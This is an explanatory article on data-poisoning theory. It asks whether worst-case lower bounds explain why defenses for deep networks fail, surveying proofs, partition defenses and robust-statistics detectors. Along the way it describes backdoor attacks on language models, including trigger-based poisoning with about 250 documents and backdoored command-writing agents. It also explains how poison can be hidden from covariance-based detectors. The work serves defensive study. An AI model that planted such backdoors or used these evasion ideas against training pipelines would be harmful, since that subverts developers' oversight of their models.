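# Do worst-case lower bounds for data poisoning explain why defenses for deep networks fail?

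## What is data poisoning, and what would it mean to prove a defense impossible?

Data poisoning means altering a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, such as emails labeled "spam" or "not spam", photographs labeled with what they show, or billions of words of text. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the model without touching its code.

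Developers write few of these examples themselves and collect the rest from websites, users and contractors. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, usually no single organization controls all the data behind a large model. Attackers have exploited this. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its users, and withdrew it within a day because some of them had taught it offensive statements. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through.

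Researchers have proposed many defenses since then, and other researchers have broken many of them. Theorists have also proved that in some settings no defense can work. Whether these theorems explain why the defenses failed depends on exactly what the theorists proved and what the successful attacks showed.

### The attacker, the defender and the poison fraction

A threat model states what the attacker and the defender can each do. In the one that matters here, the attacker contributes some of the training data but does not control the training. The defender sees the whole training set and chooses how to train, but does not know whether the set contains poison, how much, or what kind. *SCR* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned images, uses this threat model and also gives the defender a small set of trusted clean examples. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a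 survey of more than 100 papers, also covers the case where the victim pays an outside firm to do the training and the firm is the attacker. Inspecting the training set does not help there, because the victim never learns which data the firm actually used.

The poison fraction, η, is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. If η is 1%, the attacker controls 500 images in a set of 50,000. Most theorems measure the attacker's strength by η, but for language models the fraction can mislead. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on text that included poisoned documents. The attack's success depended on the number of those documents. It failed with 100 and worked with 250 at every model size, even though η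 shrank as the models grew, down to 0.00016% of the training text for the largest.

Threat models also differ in what the attacker knows. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the data, the architecture and the parameters at every step of training. A defense that holds against this attacker also holds against one who knows less, but an impossibility proof that needs such an attacker leaves open whether a real one could do the damage. In several of the theorems, the attacker reads the entire honest training set and then picks which examples to overwrite, but someone who edits a few web pages normally can't do either.

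### Three goals

Indiscriminate poisoning aims to raise a model's overall test error, its error on new inputs. NIST describes an early attack on spam filters in which attackers sent spam full of words from ordinary mail. A filter trained on these messages blocked so much legitimate email that it became useless.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker aims to change the model's prediction on a specific test input. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data so that the bank's model approves their application.

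A backdoor is a behavior planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern or condition the attacker chooses. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives the example of a spam filter. The attacker takes typical spam, adds an invisible pixel or an odd character, and labels the result "not spam". The filter learns to associate the mark with harmless mail, so the attacker can get almost any message through by adding it. The filter sorts mail without the mark as before.

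How easily a developer would notice an attack depends on its goal. Indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, as NIST points out, but a backdoor does not. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted backdoors in language models that write computer commands. After the later stages of training, the models never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of requests without the trigger. They also matched clean models in capability.

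For this reason researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, the rate was the share of triggered responses in which the model switched from English to German. Papers on targeted poisoning also report a success rate, averaged over many targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that the average hides how much easier some targets are than others.

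Backdoors also fit poorly into most of the classical theory, which assumes that honest training examples and test inputs come from the same source and that the attacker can corrupt only the training examples. Even in the theory of targeted poisoning, where the attacker knows the test input in advance, the attacker can't change it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also adds a trigger to the test input. A guarantee that a model errs on at most 1% of ordinary emails therefore doesn't limit its errors on emails with the trigger, because ordinary emails almost never contain it.

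Data-side defenses work on the training set, and there are two kinds. Detection defenses, such as spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for suspect examples and remove them, often by comparing their representations. An input's representation is the vector that a network computes for it just before the final layer. Partition defenses split the training set into separate parts, train a model on each, and take a vote among the models' predictions, so one poisoned example can change only one vote.

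### What a worst-case lower bound claims

A proof that defense is impossible gives a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do to a learner, which is any procedure that turns a training set into a classifier. Filtering the data before ordinary training counts as a learner, and so does taking a vote among fifty networks. A bound that holds for every learner therefore applies to every data-side defense, including those not yet invented.

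The usual bound has this shape:

> For every learner, there is a data distribution on which some attack with budget η raises the learner's error by at least a stated amount.

A data distribution is the source of the honest examples and sets the probability of each. The learner comes first in the statement, and the distribution may depend on it. Reversing the order would give the far stronger claim that a single distribution defeats every learner. That is false in general, because a learner that ignores its data and always outputs the right classifier for that distribution cannot be harmed by poison. Hanneke and colleagues word their main impossibility theorem with the distribution first, but their proof fixes the learner and then finds a distribution that defeats it.

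*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a game in which a learner sees many tosses of a coin and must predict one more. The attacker sees all the tosses, including the one to be predicted, and may alter a fraction η of the training tosses. Suppose there are a million training tosses, η is 1%, and the learner predicts whichever side came up more often.

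Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The attacker can cut the number of heads from about 900,000 to 890,000, but the learner still calls heads and is wrong 10% of the time, the same as without an attack. Now suppose the coin lands heads 50.5% of the time, so there are about 505,000 heads. If the toss to be called is heads, the attacker turns 10,000 heads into tails, which makes tails the majority, and the learner calls tails. If the toss is tails, the attacker does nothing and the learner calls heads. The learner is wrong nearly every time, compared with about half the time on clean data.

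A more careful learner would call at random when the count is close, with a chance of calling heads that rises gradually as the share of heads rises. This helps a great deal, but Chornomaz and colleagues proved that it cannot remove the problem. To do well on clean data, the learner must mostly call tails for a coin with a 40% chance of heads and mostly call heads for one with a 60% chance, so its chance of calling heads must rise most of the way from 0 to 1 between those two coins. The attacker can make a coin look one percentage point more or less biased than it is, which is a span of two points, and ten such spans cover the interval. On at least one of them, the learner's chance of calling heads must rise by about a tenth, and a coin in the middle of that span is hard for this learner. In general, the hard coin lies within √η of an even one, and the extra error is at least of order √η.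 Which coin is hard depends on the learner, because the steepest rise is in different places for different learners.

So the theorem is true, but the 90% coin is still easy. A defender who finds 890,000 heads in the training set can also tell that the coin is easy, because changing 1% of the tosses could not have reversed so large a majority. The lower bound guarantees that a bad case exists for each learner, but it does not show that any particular dataset is one.

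Learning theorists have made the same complaint about worst-case analysis in general. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, point out that the standard theory describes only the worst distribution at each training-set size, and that this distribution may change as the set grows. In practice the distribution stays fixed while the developer collects more data, and errors can fall much faster than the worst case suggests. For targeted poisoning, however, Chornomaz and colleagues showed that for every learner there is one fixed distribution on which the attacker can do the full damage at infinitely many training-set sizes, so more data alone does not protect that learner. The complaint still applies in part, because this distribution depends on the learner and need not resemble photographs or email.

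The role of the data is even clearer for backdoors. Manoj and Blum study linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. If the clean data leave some direction of the input space unused, an attacker can build a trigger from that direction, because the classifier can respond to it in any way without losing accuracy on clean data. The number of poisoned examples needed does not grow with the amount of clean data, much as Souly and colleagues found for language models. If the clean data instead fill a solid region, any change to the classifier that helps the attacker also causes errors on ordinary inputs, and Manoj and Blum prove that no backdoor of the kind they study can succeed.

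A lower bound supports a claim about real systems only if real data resemble the hard case. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that large models cannot be both highly accurate and secure, partly because writing differs so much from person to person. People asked to complete "the greatest of all time tennis player is" give different names, so poisoned data can be hard to tell from honest disagreement, somewhat like the case of the nearly even coin. The resemblance to the hard case seems plausible for opinions in text. It is weaker for image classification, where, as the paper notes, people mostly give the same picture the same label, and most of the backdoor defenses that researchers have built and tested are for images.

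### Three reasons for a defense to fail

A defense may have failed because it had too little information or computing time, or because it relied on an assumption that the attacker violated.

The most final kind of failure comes from a lack of information. Hanneke and colleagues build their lower bound from rare inputs. Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, the attacker may alter 100 of them, and one rare kind of input appears about 50 times. The attacker can relabel every copy. The defender then has exactly the training set that would have arisen if the false label had been true and nobody had attacked, and no amount of computing can distinguish the two cases. An attacker who can only add examples does almost as well by matching each honest copy with a copy that has the opposite label. The defender can then see that something is wrong but not which labels are correct. Outside information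 would help, such as the trusted examples in the threat model of *SCR*, but a few hundred of those would contain only one or two copies of so rare an input. A statistical lower bound proves this kind of failure, and it holds for every learner, even with unlimited computing time.

In other cases the data contain the information a defender needs, but extracting it takes too long. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 examples fit some simple rule and the 10 poisoned ones do not. A defender could try removing every possible set of 10 and check whether the rest fit, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ such sets. The slowness of this search proves little, since a faster method may exist. A computational lower bound rules out every method that runs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Hanneke and colleagues do not consider computing time, so their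 theorem cannot establish this kind of failure.

The remaining reason is specific to the particular defense. According to NIST, methods that clean a training set generally start from the insight that poisoned examples typically differ from regular ones. A detector has to measure a specific difference, such as whether poisoned images form a separate group among the representations of their class. An attacker who knows what the detector measures can craft poison that blends in. An attack designed with knowledge of the defense is called an adaptive attack. NIST wants people who propose a defense to try to break it themselves, because defenses that look strong against existing attacks often fail quickly against new ones. When a detector fails in this way, the poison may still be easy to find with another measurement.

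All three cases can produce the same high attack success rate, so the rate alone does not identify the cause. If another method finds the poison in the same training set, the first detector's assumption was at fault. To show that the cause was a lack of information, one has to give an honest history that would have produced the same data but calls for a different answer. To show that it was a lack of time, one has to prove that no fast method works on data of that kind, and the failure of the fast methods tried so far does not prove this.

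## How much damage can no learner avoid, even with unlimited computing time?

A defender with unlimited computing time can still lack the information needed to find the right answer. Theorists have calculated the resulting error, which depends on the poison fraction η, how varied the possible rules are, and whether the attacker knows which test input matters.

### The classical limit

In 1985, Leslie Valiant added malicious errors to the standard mathematical model of learning, which he had introduced a year earlier. Each time the learner asks for an example, it gets one chosen by the attacker with probability η and an honest one otherwise. The attacker knows the correct rule, the data distribution and the state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. In 1993, Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* studied the largest η that any algorithm could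 tolerate, regardless of its running time.

In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) states the limit as follows: no learner can guarantee an error below ε if the attacker controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) or more of the examples. For example, suppose that 1% of inputs belong to a rare kind whose label the learner doesn't know. The attacker controls 0.99% of the examples and always sends the rare kind with the wrong label. Honest examples of the rare kind also make up 0.99% of the data, so the learner sees both labels equally often and can't tell which is correct, however much data it collects.

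For small η, no learner can guarantee an error below about η. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) points out that this limit also applies to an attacker who sees the whole training set before deciding which examples to replace. Kearns and Li drew the fairly hopeful conclusion that a learner can compensate for errors of any kind in the data if their rate is kept low.

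### What the attacker gains by knowing the test input

Kearns and Li's attacker wants to raise the overall error and has to spread the budget over many inputs. In targeted poisoning, the attacker can use the whole budget on one input. How much this helps depends on the VC dimension, d, of the class of classifiers that might be correct. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane, d is 3, because lines can label some sets of three points in all eight ways but no set of four in all sixteen. In any class there are d points for which knowing the labels of all but one doesn't help predict the last.

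Hanneke and colleagues assume that some classifier in the class is perfect. They count a test input as an error if an attacker who knows the input in advance can make the learner misclassify it. Under these conditions, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to d·η.

Extending the earlier example, in which the attacker could alter 100 of 10,000 examples and relabel all 50 or so copies of a rare input, shows where the factor d comes from. Suppose d is 11, with ten rare kinds of input that each make up 0.5% of the data and one common kind that makes up the other 95%. Coin flips decided the correct labels of the rare kinds. An attacker who doesn't know the test input can relabel every copy of only two rare kinds, which puts 1% of test inputs at risk, in line with the classical limit. An attacker who does know it can relabel every copy of that one kind, so all ten rare kinds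 are at risk, which is 5% of test inputs.

On those inputs the learner can do no better than guess. If it follows the labels it sees, the attacker makes them all wrong. If it gives the same answer regardless of the labels, it is right only half the time. The error is therefore at least about 2.5%, and a larger d allows a greater number of rare kinds of input. The general proof follows the same steps with conservative constants and gives an unavoidable error of dη/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller.

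Hanneke and colleagues also built a learner that matches this rate. This partition defense splits the n training examples into about 7ηn parts, trains a classifier on each, and predicts by vote. The attacker's ηn examples can reach only about a seventh of the parts, so the vote fails only on inputs that many of the classifiers would have got wrong without the attack. With more parts, the attacker would have to change more votes, but each classifier would have less data and make more mistakes.

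Suppose d is 10, η is 0.1% and there are 50,000 examples. The attacker controls 50 of them, and the learner makes 350 parts of about 143 examples each. A classifier trained on one clean part has an error of at most about 7%. The proof multiplies this by six to allow for the attack, so the guaranteed maximum error is 42% (in general, 42dη). The lower bound is 0.03%. The theorems therefore establish how the worst-case error grows with d and η, but they leave its size uncertain by a factor of more than a thousand.

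### Few poisoned examples in a large dataset

When the poisoned fraction η is fixed, collecting more data adds more parts of the same size and does not improve the guarantee. The defender does better if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) proved that in that case any class learnable from clean data remains learnable under targeted poisoning, at least when some classifier in the class makes no errors.

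One of their learners trains only on a small random sample. If 1,000 of a billion examples are poisoned and the learner picks 1,000, the chance that it picks any poisoned ones is at most 0.1%. The drawback is that it leaves the other 999,999,000 examples unused. This method works only if the attacker can't predict which examples the learner will pick. Gao and colleagues handle an attacker who can by splitting the data into about a million parts and taking a vote. The 1,000 poisoned examples are then in at most 0.1% of the parts.

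The attacks on language models described earlier, in which about 250 documents were enough at every model size, fall into this regime. A model trained on a random sample with no poisoned documents would not learn the backdoor, so the learner had enough information to avoid these attacks. But a sample small enough to be likely to miss every poisoned document would produce a much less capable model, and few developers would accept that.

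Gao and colleagues proved a result for fixed η that seems to contradict the guarantee of Hanneke and colleagues. They consider linear classifiers in three dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin, for which d is 3. An attacker who only relabels examples can push the error as close to 100% as desired, however small η is. In their construction, the inputs lie on two circles, one above the other, with opposite labels. The attacker relabels a short arc around the test input and the diametrically opposite arc on the other circle. A tilted plane fits the altered labels perfectly, so the data look like unaltered data from a different rule. A learner precise enough to detect the short arc will fit its altered labels and get the test input wrong.

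The results are compatible because this one applies only to learners whose error on clean data falls toward zero as the dataset grows, which is not guaranteed for the vote of Hanneke and colleagues. Each of its classifiers trains on only about 1/(7η) examples, however large the dataset is, and that is too few to learn most such arcs reliably. With d = 3 and η = 0.1%, the vote's error stays below about 13% under any attack, but some of that error may remain when nobody attacks. If a learner keeps refining its rule as data arrive, an attacker can forge the refinements. The alternative is to ignore any detail that rests on so few examples, even if it is true.

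Gao and colleagues also attacked several real models, including nearest-neighbor classifiers, logistic regression and convolutional networks, a type of neural network common in image recognition. The more accurate methods tended to be more vulnerable, possibly because they memorize more of their training data. Dropout and L2 regularization, two standard ways of limiting overfitting, did not help. These results fit the trade-off in the theory, but comparing a few models can't show that the trade-off caused them.

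### When no classifier is perfect

Real labels often contain honest mistakes and disagreements, so researchers measure excess error, the error beyond that of the best classifier in the class. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the lowest excess error any learner can guarantee is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. If d is 10 and η is 0.1%, then dη is 1% but √(dη) is 10%, so an attacker can do much more damage when labels are noisy.

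In the earlier game with a single coin, the unavoidable damage was √η. For larger d, Chornomaz and colleagues use d coins with different biases, and each training example is a toss of one of them. An attacker who knows which coin the learner must predict can use the whole budget on that coin's tosses. These are only 1/d of the data, so the attacker controls a share dη of them, and the damage rises from √η to √(dη). The proof draws the biases independently at random so that a learner can't infer one coin's bias from the others.

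To reach this rate, a learner has to make some of its choices at random. Hanneke and colleagues showed that an attacker can push the error of a deterministic learner, which always gives the same answer for the same data, to about twice the optimal error or more. Such a learner must call tails if every toss was tails, and heads if every toss was heads, or it fails even without an attack. As the coin's bias moves from one extreme to the other, the chance that the learner calls heads changes smoothly from 0 to 1, so at some bias it is exactly one half. For a coin with that bias, changing at most 4,000 tosses is enough to reverse the learner's answer on almost every sequence of a million. An attacker who controls 0.4% of the tosses can therefore make the learner wrong nearly every time, while the best possible prediction for a coin is wrong at most half the time.

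The learner of Chornomaz and colleagues picks a classifier at random, and each additional training error lowers a classifier's probability of being picked by a fixed factor. Altering a share η of the examples changes any classifier's training error by at most η, so the probabilities shift only a little. The factor must be large enough that the learner doesn't often pick bad classifiers, but not so large that the learner becomes almost deterministic. The best choice of factor gives an excess error of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

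A learner can get the same protection even if the attacker sees its random numbers before altering the data. In the coin game, the learner could draw a random threshold near one half and call heads if the share of heads exceeds it. An attacker who sees the threshold can generally change the call only if the coin's bias is close to it. The bias was fixed before the learner drew the threshold, so the two are usually too far apart.

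### About √n replacements against any deterministic learner

The attack on deterministic learners relies on concentration of measure, which applies well beyond coins. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, used it to attack any deterministic learner on any data distribution. Suppose a learner trained on a random clean dataset has a chance p of getting a certain test input wrong. An attacker can raise that chance to at least 1 − γ by replacing at most √(n · ln(1/(pγ))) of the n examples with other correctly labeled ones.

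An attacker can raise the chance of misleading the learner from 1% to 99% by replacing at most 679 of 50,000 training images, or 1.4%. If the chance starts at one in ten billion, the attacker needs at most 1,175 replacements. This works because random datasets differ so much from one another that even a rare dataset that misleads the learner is only a few hundred replacements away from a typical one.

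This theorem is closer to practice than the others in one respect, because it does not rely on a specially chosen distribution and so would apply to photographs. But the attacker must know the entire training set, and the theorem guarantees only that suitable replacements exist, not that anyone can find them quickly. (Some attacks based on the same mathematics run in polynomial time, including those on test inputs in *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019).) As Hanneke and colleagues note, work of this kind also does not establish what fraction of test inputs is vulnerable. Inputs that the learner almost never gets wrong can be much safer. A vote among very many separately trained classifiers can make p extremely small for most inputs, which is how Gao and colleagues can defend against √n replacements without contradicting this theorem.

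### What the bounds imply for an image network

As an example, a small image network with about 270,000 parameters trains on 50,000 images, 150 of them poisoned, so η is 0.3%. Its exact VC dimension is hard to determine, but for common designs it is usually at least comparable to the number of parameters, so 270,000 is a reasonable rough figure. The table shows the bounds of Hanneke and colleagues for this network and for a class with d = 10, assuming a perfect classifier exists in each case.

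| d | η | d·η | Error no learner can avoid on the worst distribution | Error the voting learner guarantees on every distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.03% | at most 42% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.03 | 0.09% | no guarantee (formula gives 126%) |
| 270,000 | 0.3% | 810 | 1% | no guarantee (formula gives 3.4 million percent) |

A guarantee that the error will not exceed 3.4 million percent is vacuous: it is true but rules nothing out. Constants aside, the guarantee becomes vacuous once η exceeds about 1/d. For the network, 1/d of the training set is less than a fifth of one image, so a single poisoned image is enough. The estimate of d is rough, but this hardly matters, because with 150 poisoned images the guarantee is vacuous for any class with d of 8 or more. The bounds for noisy labels are even looser. The explicit guarantee of Chornomaz and colleagues drops below 100% only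 when dη is less than about 0.000004.

The lower bound, by contrast, is still informative when d is large. The 1% in the table is a cap that keeps the proof simple, and the same construction can do much more damage. If all inputs are divided into 667 kinds, each with a label decided by a coin flip, each kind appears about 75 times among 50,000 examples. The attacker can alter 150 examples, so every kind is at risk and the learner can only guess. A class with a VC dimension of 270,000 contains a perfect classifier for such data. Therefore, no defense can withstand 150 poisoned examples on every dataset that such a class could fit, and a defense that works must rely on some further fact about the data.

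Photographs may well be easier to defend than the hard dataset. In that dataset, the labels of 666 kinds of example give no information about the label of the last kind, whereas pictures of cats resemble one another, so thousands of correctly labeled ones may outweigh 150 poisoned ones. The relevant d is also not necessarily the network's, because the theorems concern the class that contains the correct rule and let the defender use any learner. If a much smaller class contained a good rule for classifying photographs, its smaller d would apply. Nobody knows the smallest such class. The Lethal Dose Conjecture, a later proposal about the limits of defense, replaces d with the number of clean examples a task requires.

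A vacuous guarantee does not show that the network is fragile. The corresponding guarantee for clean data, an error of at most d/(n + 1), comes to 540% for this network, yet networks of this size can classify photographs well. Poisoning could still do serious damage, because the lower bounds apply to the best possible learner, and ordinary training may do far worse.

Suppose an attacker defeats this network with the 150 images. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues does not explain the success, because it guarantees the attacker nothing with so few replacements. The bound of Hanneke and colleagues would explain it only if the photographs resembled the 667 unrelated kinds. If the attack is a backdoor, the attacker also changes the test input, which neither theorem allows. A better learner might have resisted the same 150 images.

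## What does limited computing time add to the difficulty?

Theorists have studied the effect of limited computing time most closely in the problem of estimating the mean and covariance of high-dimensional data after an attacker has altered a fraction η of the examples. This problem resembles what practical detectors do.

Such a detector looks for images whose representations, vectors of perhaps 64 or 512 numbers, lie unusually far from the rest. It needs the mean of the clean examples and often their covariance, which describes how much they vary in every direction. Poison distorts estimates of both. Spectral signatures measures distances from the ordinary mean along a single direction, while SPECTRE, a later detector, first estimates the clean covariance with methods that resist poison.

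The theory usually assumes that the clean examples follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Each example has m coordinates.

### The price of speed for the mean

The median works well with one coordinate. Suppose the clean values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker deletes the top 1%. The average of the remaining values falls to −0.027, but the median falls only to −0.013.

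No method can improve much on the median. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains why the error must be at least of order η. If two Gaussians have means about η apart, an attacker can add examples to each so that the resulting distributions are identical, and then no amount of data can reveal which Gaussian was the original.

With m coordinates, the median of each coordinate is still accurate to about η, but the errors can add up to as much as η√m. For η = 1% and 512 coordinates, that is 0.23 standard deviations. An estimator can reduce the total error to order η by taking medians along many directions and finding a point that agrees with all of them. But the number of directions grows exponentially with m, and 2⁵¹² is about 10¹⁵⁴, so nobody could run this method on real representations.

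In 2016, two groups of theorists published much faster methods. One of these, the filter, finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there exceeds what clean data would have, some poison must lie far out in that direction. The filter removes the most extreme examples and repeats until no direction has excess variance. It runs in polynomial time, and its error is of order η√log(1/η), however large m is.

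At η = 1%, √log(1/η) is about 2.1, so requiring a fast algorithm roughly doubles the error. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the theorems leave constant factors unspecified and the calculation sets them to 1. The one-coordinate example suggests where the factor comes from. The filter only removes suspicious examples, so it cannot restore the top 1% after the attacker deletes them. Its error is then that of the average, which is about twice that of the median.

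Unlimited computing time would barely improve a detector, because it would reduce the error in the estimated class average by only about 0.01 standard deviations. With 5,000 clean images in a class and m coordinates, chance alone puts the average off by about √(m/5,000) standard deviations, which is 0.11 for 64 coordinates and 0.32 for 512. Reducing that chance error to 0.01 would take about m/0.01² images per class, or 640,000 for 64 coordinates and 5 million for 512.

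### Statistical queries

A better polynomial-time algorithm might still remove the factor of 2. Nobody knows how to prove that every such algorithm must fail on problems of this kind, so theorists instead prove it for a large family of algorithms.

A statistical query (SQ) algorithm works from averages instead of individual examples. It chooses a function that assigns every possible example a number between −1 and 1, then asks for the function's average over the distribution that the data come from. The answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ, and the error may be the one that most harms the algorithm. The algorithm can use each answer to choose its next function. For example, a typical query asks for the average product of two coordinates, suitably scaled, and about 131,000 such queries give the whole covariance matrix for 512 coordinates.

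An ordinary program can answer a query to within a tolerance τ by averaging about 1/τ² examples, as Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026) note in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*. A class of 5,000 images therefore supports a tolerance of about 0.014. An SQ lower bound means that an algorithm needs either an enormous number of queries, which takes too long, or at least one query so precise that answering it takes a great many examples.

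The family includes the filter, and it is broad because most statistical methods work from averages. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) lists spectral methods, moment-based methods, and local search among those that fit the model.

The model leaves out methods that exploit exact algebraic relations between individual examples. Suppose each example is a string of bits, and its label records whether a secret subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Averages reveal almost nothing about the subset, but each labeled example gives a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations quickly. LLL, an algorithm that searches for short combinations of vectors, can do something similar with real numbers. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (2024) notes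 that SQ bounds do not cover LLL.

Lattice-based methods tolerate very little noise, according to the survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025). *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) used LLL to find a hidden structure in m dimensions from only m + 1 examples, but the data had to be free of noise. The hard cases in the SQ bounds include noise, so LLL does not get around those bounds. Representations of photographs are also noisy, so the SQ bounds' omission of lattice-based methods probably matters little for detectors.

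### How to hide poison from averages

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart build their hard cases by confining all the evidence to one direction. They start with a standard Gaussian distribution, which has variance 1 in every direction, and pick a direction v that the learner does not know. They replace the Gaussian along v with another distribution, A, and leave the data Gaussian in all directions perpendicular to v.

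They choose A so that its low moments match those of the Gaussian. The first moment of a distribution is the average value, the second is the average square, the third is the average cube, and so on.

For covariance, A is a mixture of three bell curves. At η = 1%, the clean examples have a variance of only 0.19 along v, about a fifth of their variance in any other direction. The attacker puts half the poison near 8.9 and half near −8.9, which brings the total variance along v to exactly 1. The mixture is symmetric around zero, so the average value and the average cube are both zero, as they are for the Gaussian. The first moment that differs is the fourth, which is about 69 instead of 3.

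Anyone who knew v would find the poison at once, because virtually all clean examples lie within 2 of the center along v. A detector that computes the covariance, however, measures a variance of 1 in every direction, so the filter stops immediately without removing anything.

Guessing v does not work either, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√m, or 0.044 for 512 coordinates. Seen from a direction at such an angle, A is so blurred that it looks almost exactly Gaussian. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart measure how much two hard cases with hidden directions v and v′ resemble each other, beyond both resembling a Gaussian, and prove that this correlation is at most

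> |v · v′|^(j + 1) × χ²(A, N(0,1)).

Here v · v′ is the cosine of the angle between v and v′, j is the number of matching moments, and χ² measures how far A is from a Gaussian. In the covariance example, j is 3, so the first factor is about 1/m² for typical directions.

A high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and any of them could be the hidden one. A query can distinguish a hard case from plain Gaussian data only if its answers for the two differ by more than the tolerance. When the correlations are about 1/m², a query with a tolerance well above 1/m can distinguish only a tiny fraction of the possible directions from plain Gaussian data. The algorithm must therefore make exponentially many queries or make one with a tolerance of about 1/m, which takes about m² examples to answer.

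When A matches j moments of a standard Gaussian, the number of examples needed grows to about m^((j + 1)/2). For the mean, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart construct an A that is within about η of a Gaussian with a shifted center but still matches a standard Gaussian in a number of moments that grows as η shrinks. The attacker has to delete examples as well as add them so that the two changes cancel in the low moments.

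### The three gaps

The table gives the main results, with the last two rows for a fixed accuracy.

| What the defender estimates | With unlimited time | With efficient SQ methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, when the covariance is known | error of order η | error of order η√log(1/η) |
| Covariance, to within a factor of 2 in every direction | about m examples | about m² examples |
| Mean with only k nonzero coordinates | about k log m examples | about k² examples |

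The exact theorems contain a constant c that sets how close they come to these figures.

- For the mean, c is at most 1/2. An SQ algorithm with an error of order η·log(1/η)^(1/2 − c) needs at least 2^(m^Ω(1)) queries or a tolerance below m^(−Ω(log(1/η)^(c/2))), where Ω hides a constant factor.
- For the covariance, c is below 1/6 and the hard case has η = c/ln m. The algorithm needs at least 2^Ω(m^(c/3)) queries or one query that takes about m^(2 − 5c) examples to answer.
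- For the sparse mean, c is below 1, η is of order k^(−c/4), and m is at least 8k². The algorithm needs at least m^Ω(c·k^c) queries or one query that takes about k^(2 − 3c) examples.

The bound for the mean no longer applies if the attacker can only add examples, as is normal for someone who posts material on the web. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gives a polynomial-time method for estimating the mean with an error of order η, and *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) studies how to reach that error in nearly linear time. The other two bounds hold even if the attacker can only add examples.

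Even when the attacker can delete examples, the bound for the mean is weak at realistic values of η. The number of matching moments in the proof grows like the fourth root of log(1/η), which is about 1.5 at η = 1%. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart also found an algorithm that reaches an error of order η. Its running time grows as m raised to a power of order √log(1/η), which is about 2 at η = 1%, ignoring constants.

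The sparse gap is also small. If 8 of 512 coordinates are nonzero, k log m is about 50 and k² is 64, so a class of 5,000 images far exceeds both. Only the covariance gap is large enough to examine further.

### Covariance with 5,000 images

Suppose a training set has 50,000 images divided equally among ten classes, so each class has 5,000. With 64 coordinates, m² is 4,096, slightly less than the number of images in each class. With 512 coordinates, m² is 262,144, about 52 times the number of images in each class. On this comparison, 5,000 images would be far too few for any efficient SQ method using 512 coordinates, although they could be enough with unlimited computing time.

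The comparison ignores the poison fraction η, but later work shows that the number of examples needed depends heavily on it. The 2017 theorem concerns poison fractions that barely shrink as m grows. Earlier polynomial-time methods needed about ηm² examples. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) gives a polynomial-time method that needs only about η²m² + m. A lower bound for low-degree polynomial tests, another broad family of methods, nearly matches this number.

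When η is below about 1/√m, the term η²m² is smaller than m, and the gap closes. The hidden-direction example shows why. A smaller amount of poison must lie farther from the center to make up the missing variance, which makes it easier to detect by comparing pairs of examples. At η = 1%, the inner product of two poisoned examples (the sum of the products of their coordinates) is about 80 or −80, while that of two clean examples with 512 coordinates is typically about 23 in size. In a class of 5,000 with 50 poisoned images, each poisoned image would have about 25 inner products larger than 80 in size, and each clean image about two. At η = 10%, the poison needs to lie only 2.8 from the center, and the inner products of poisoned pairs fall to about 8, which is too small to distinguish from random variation.

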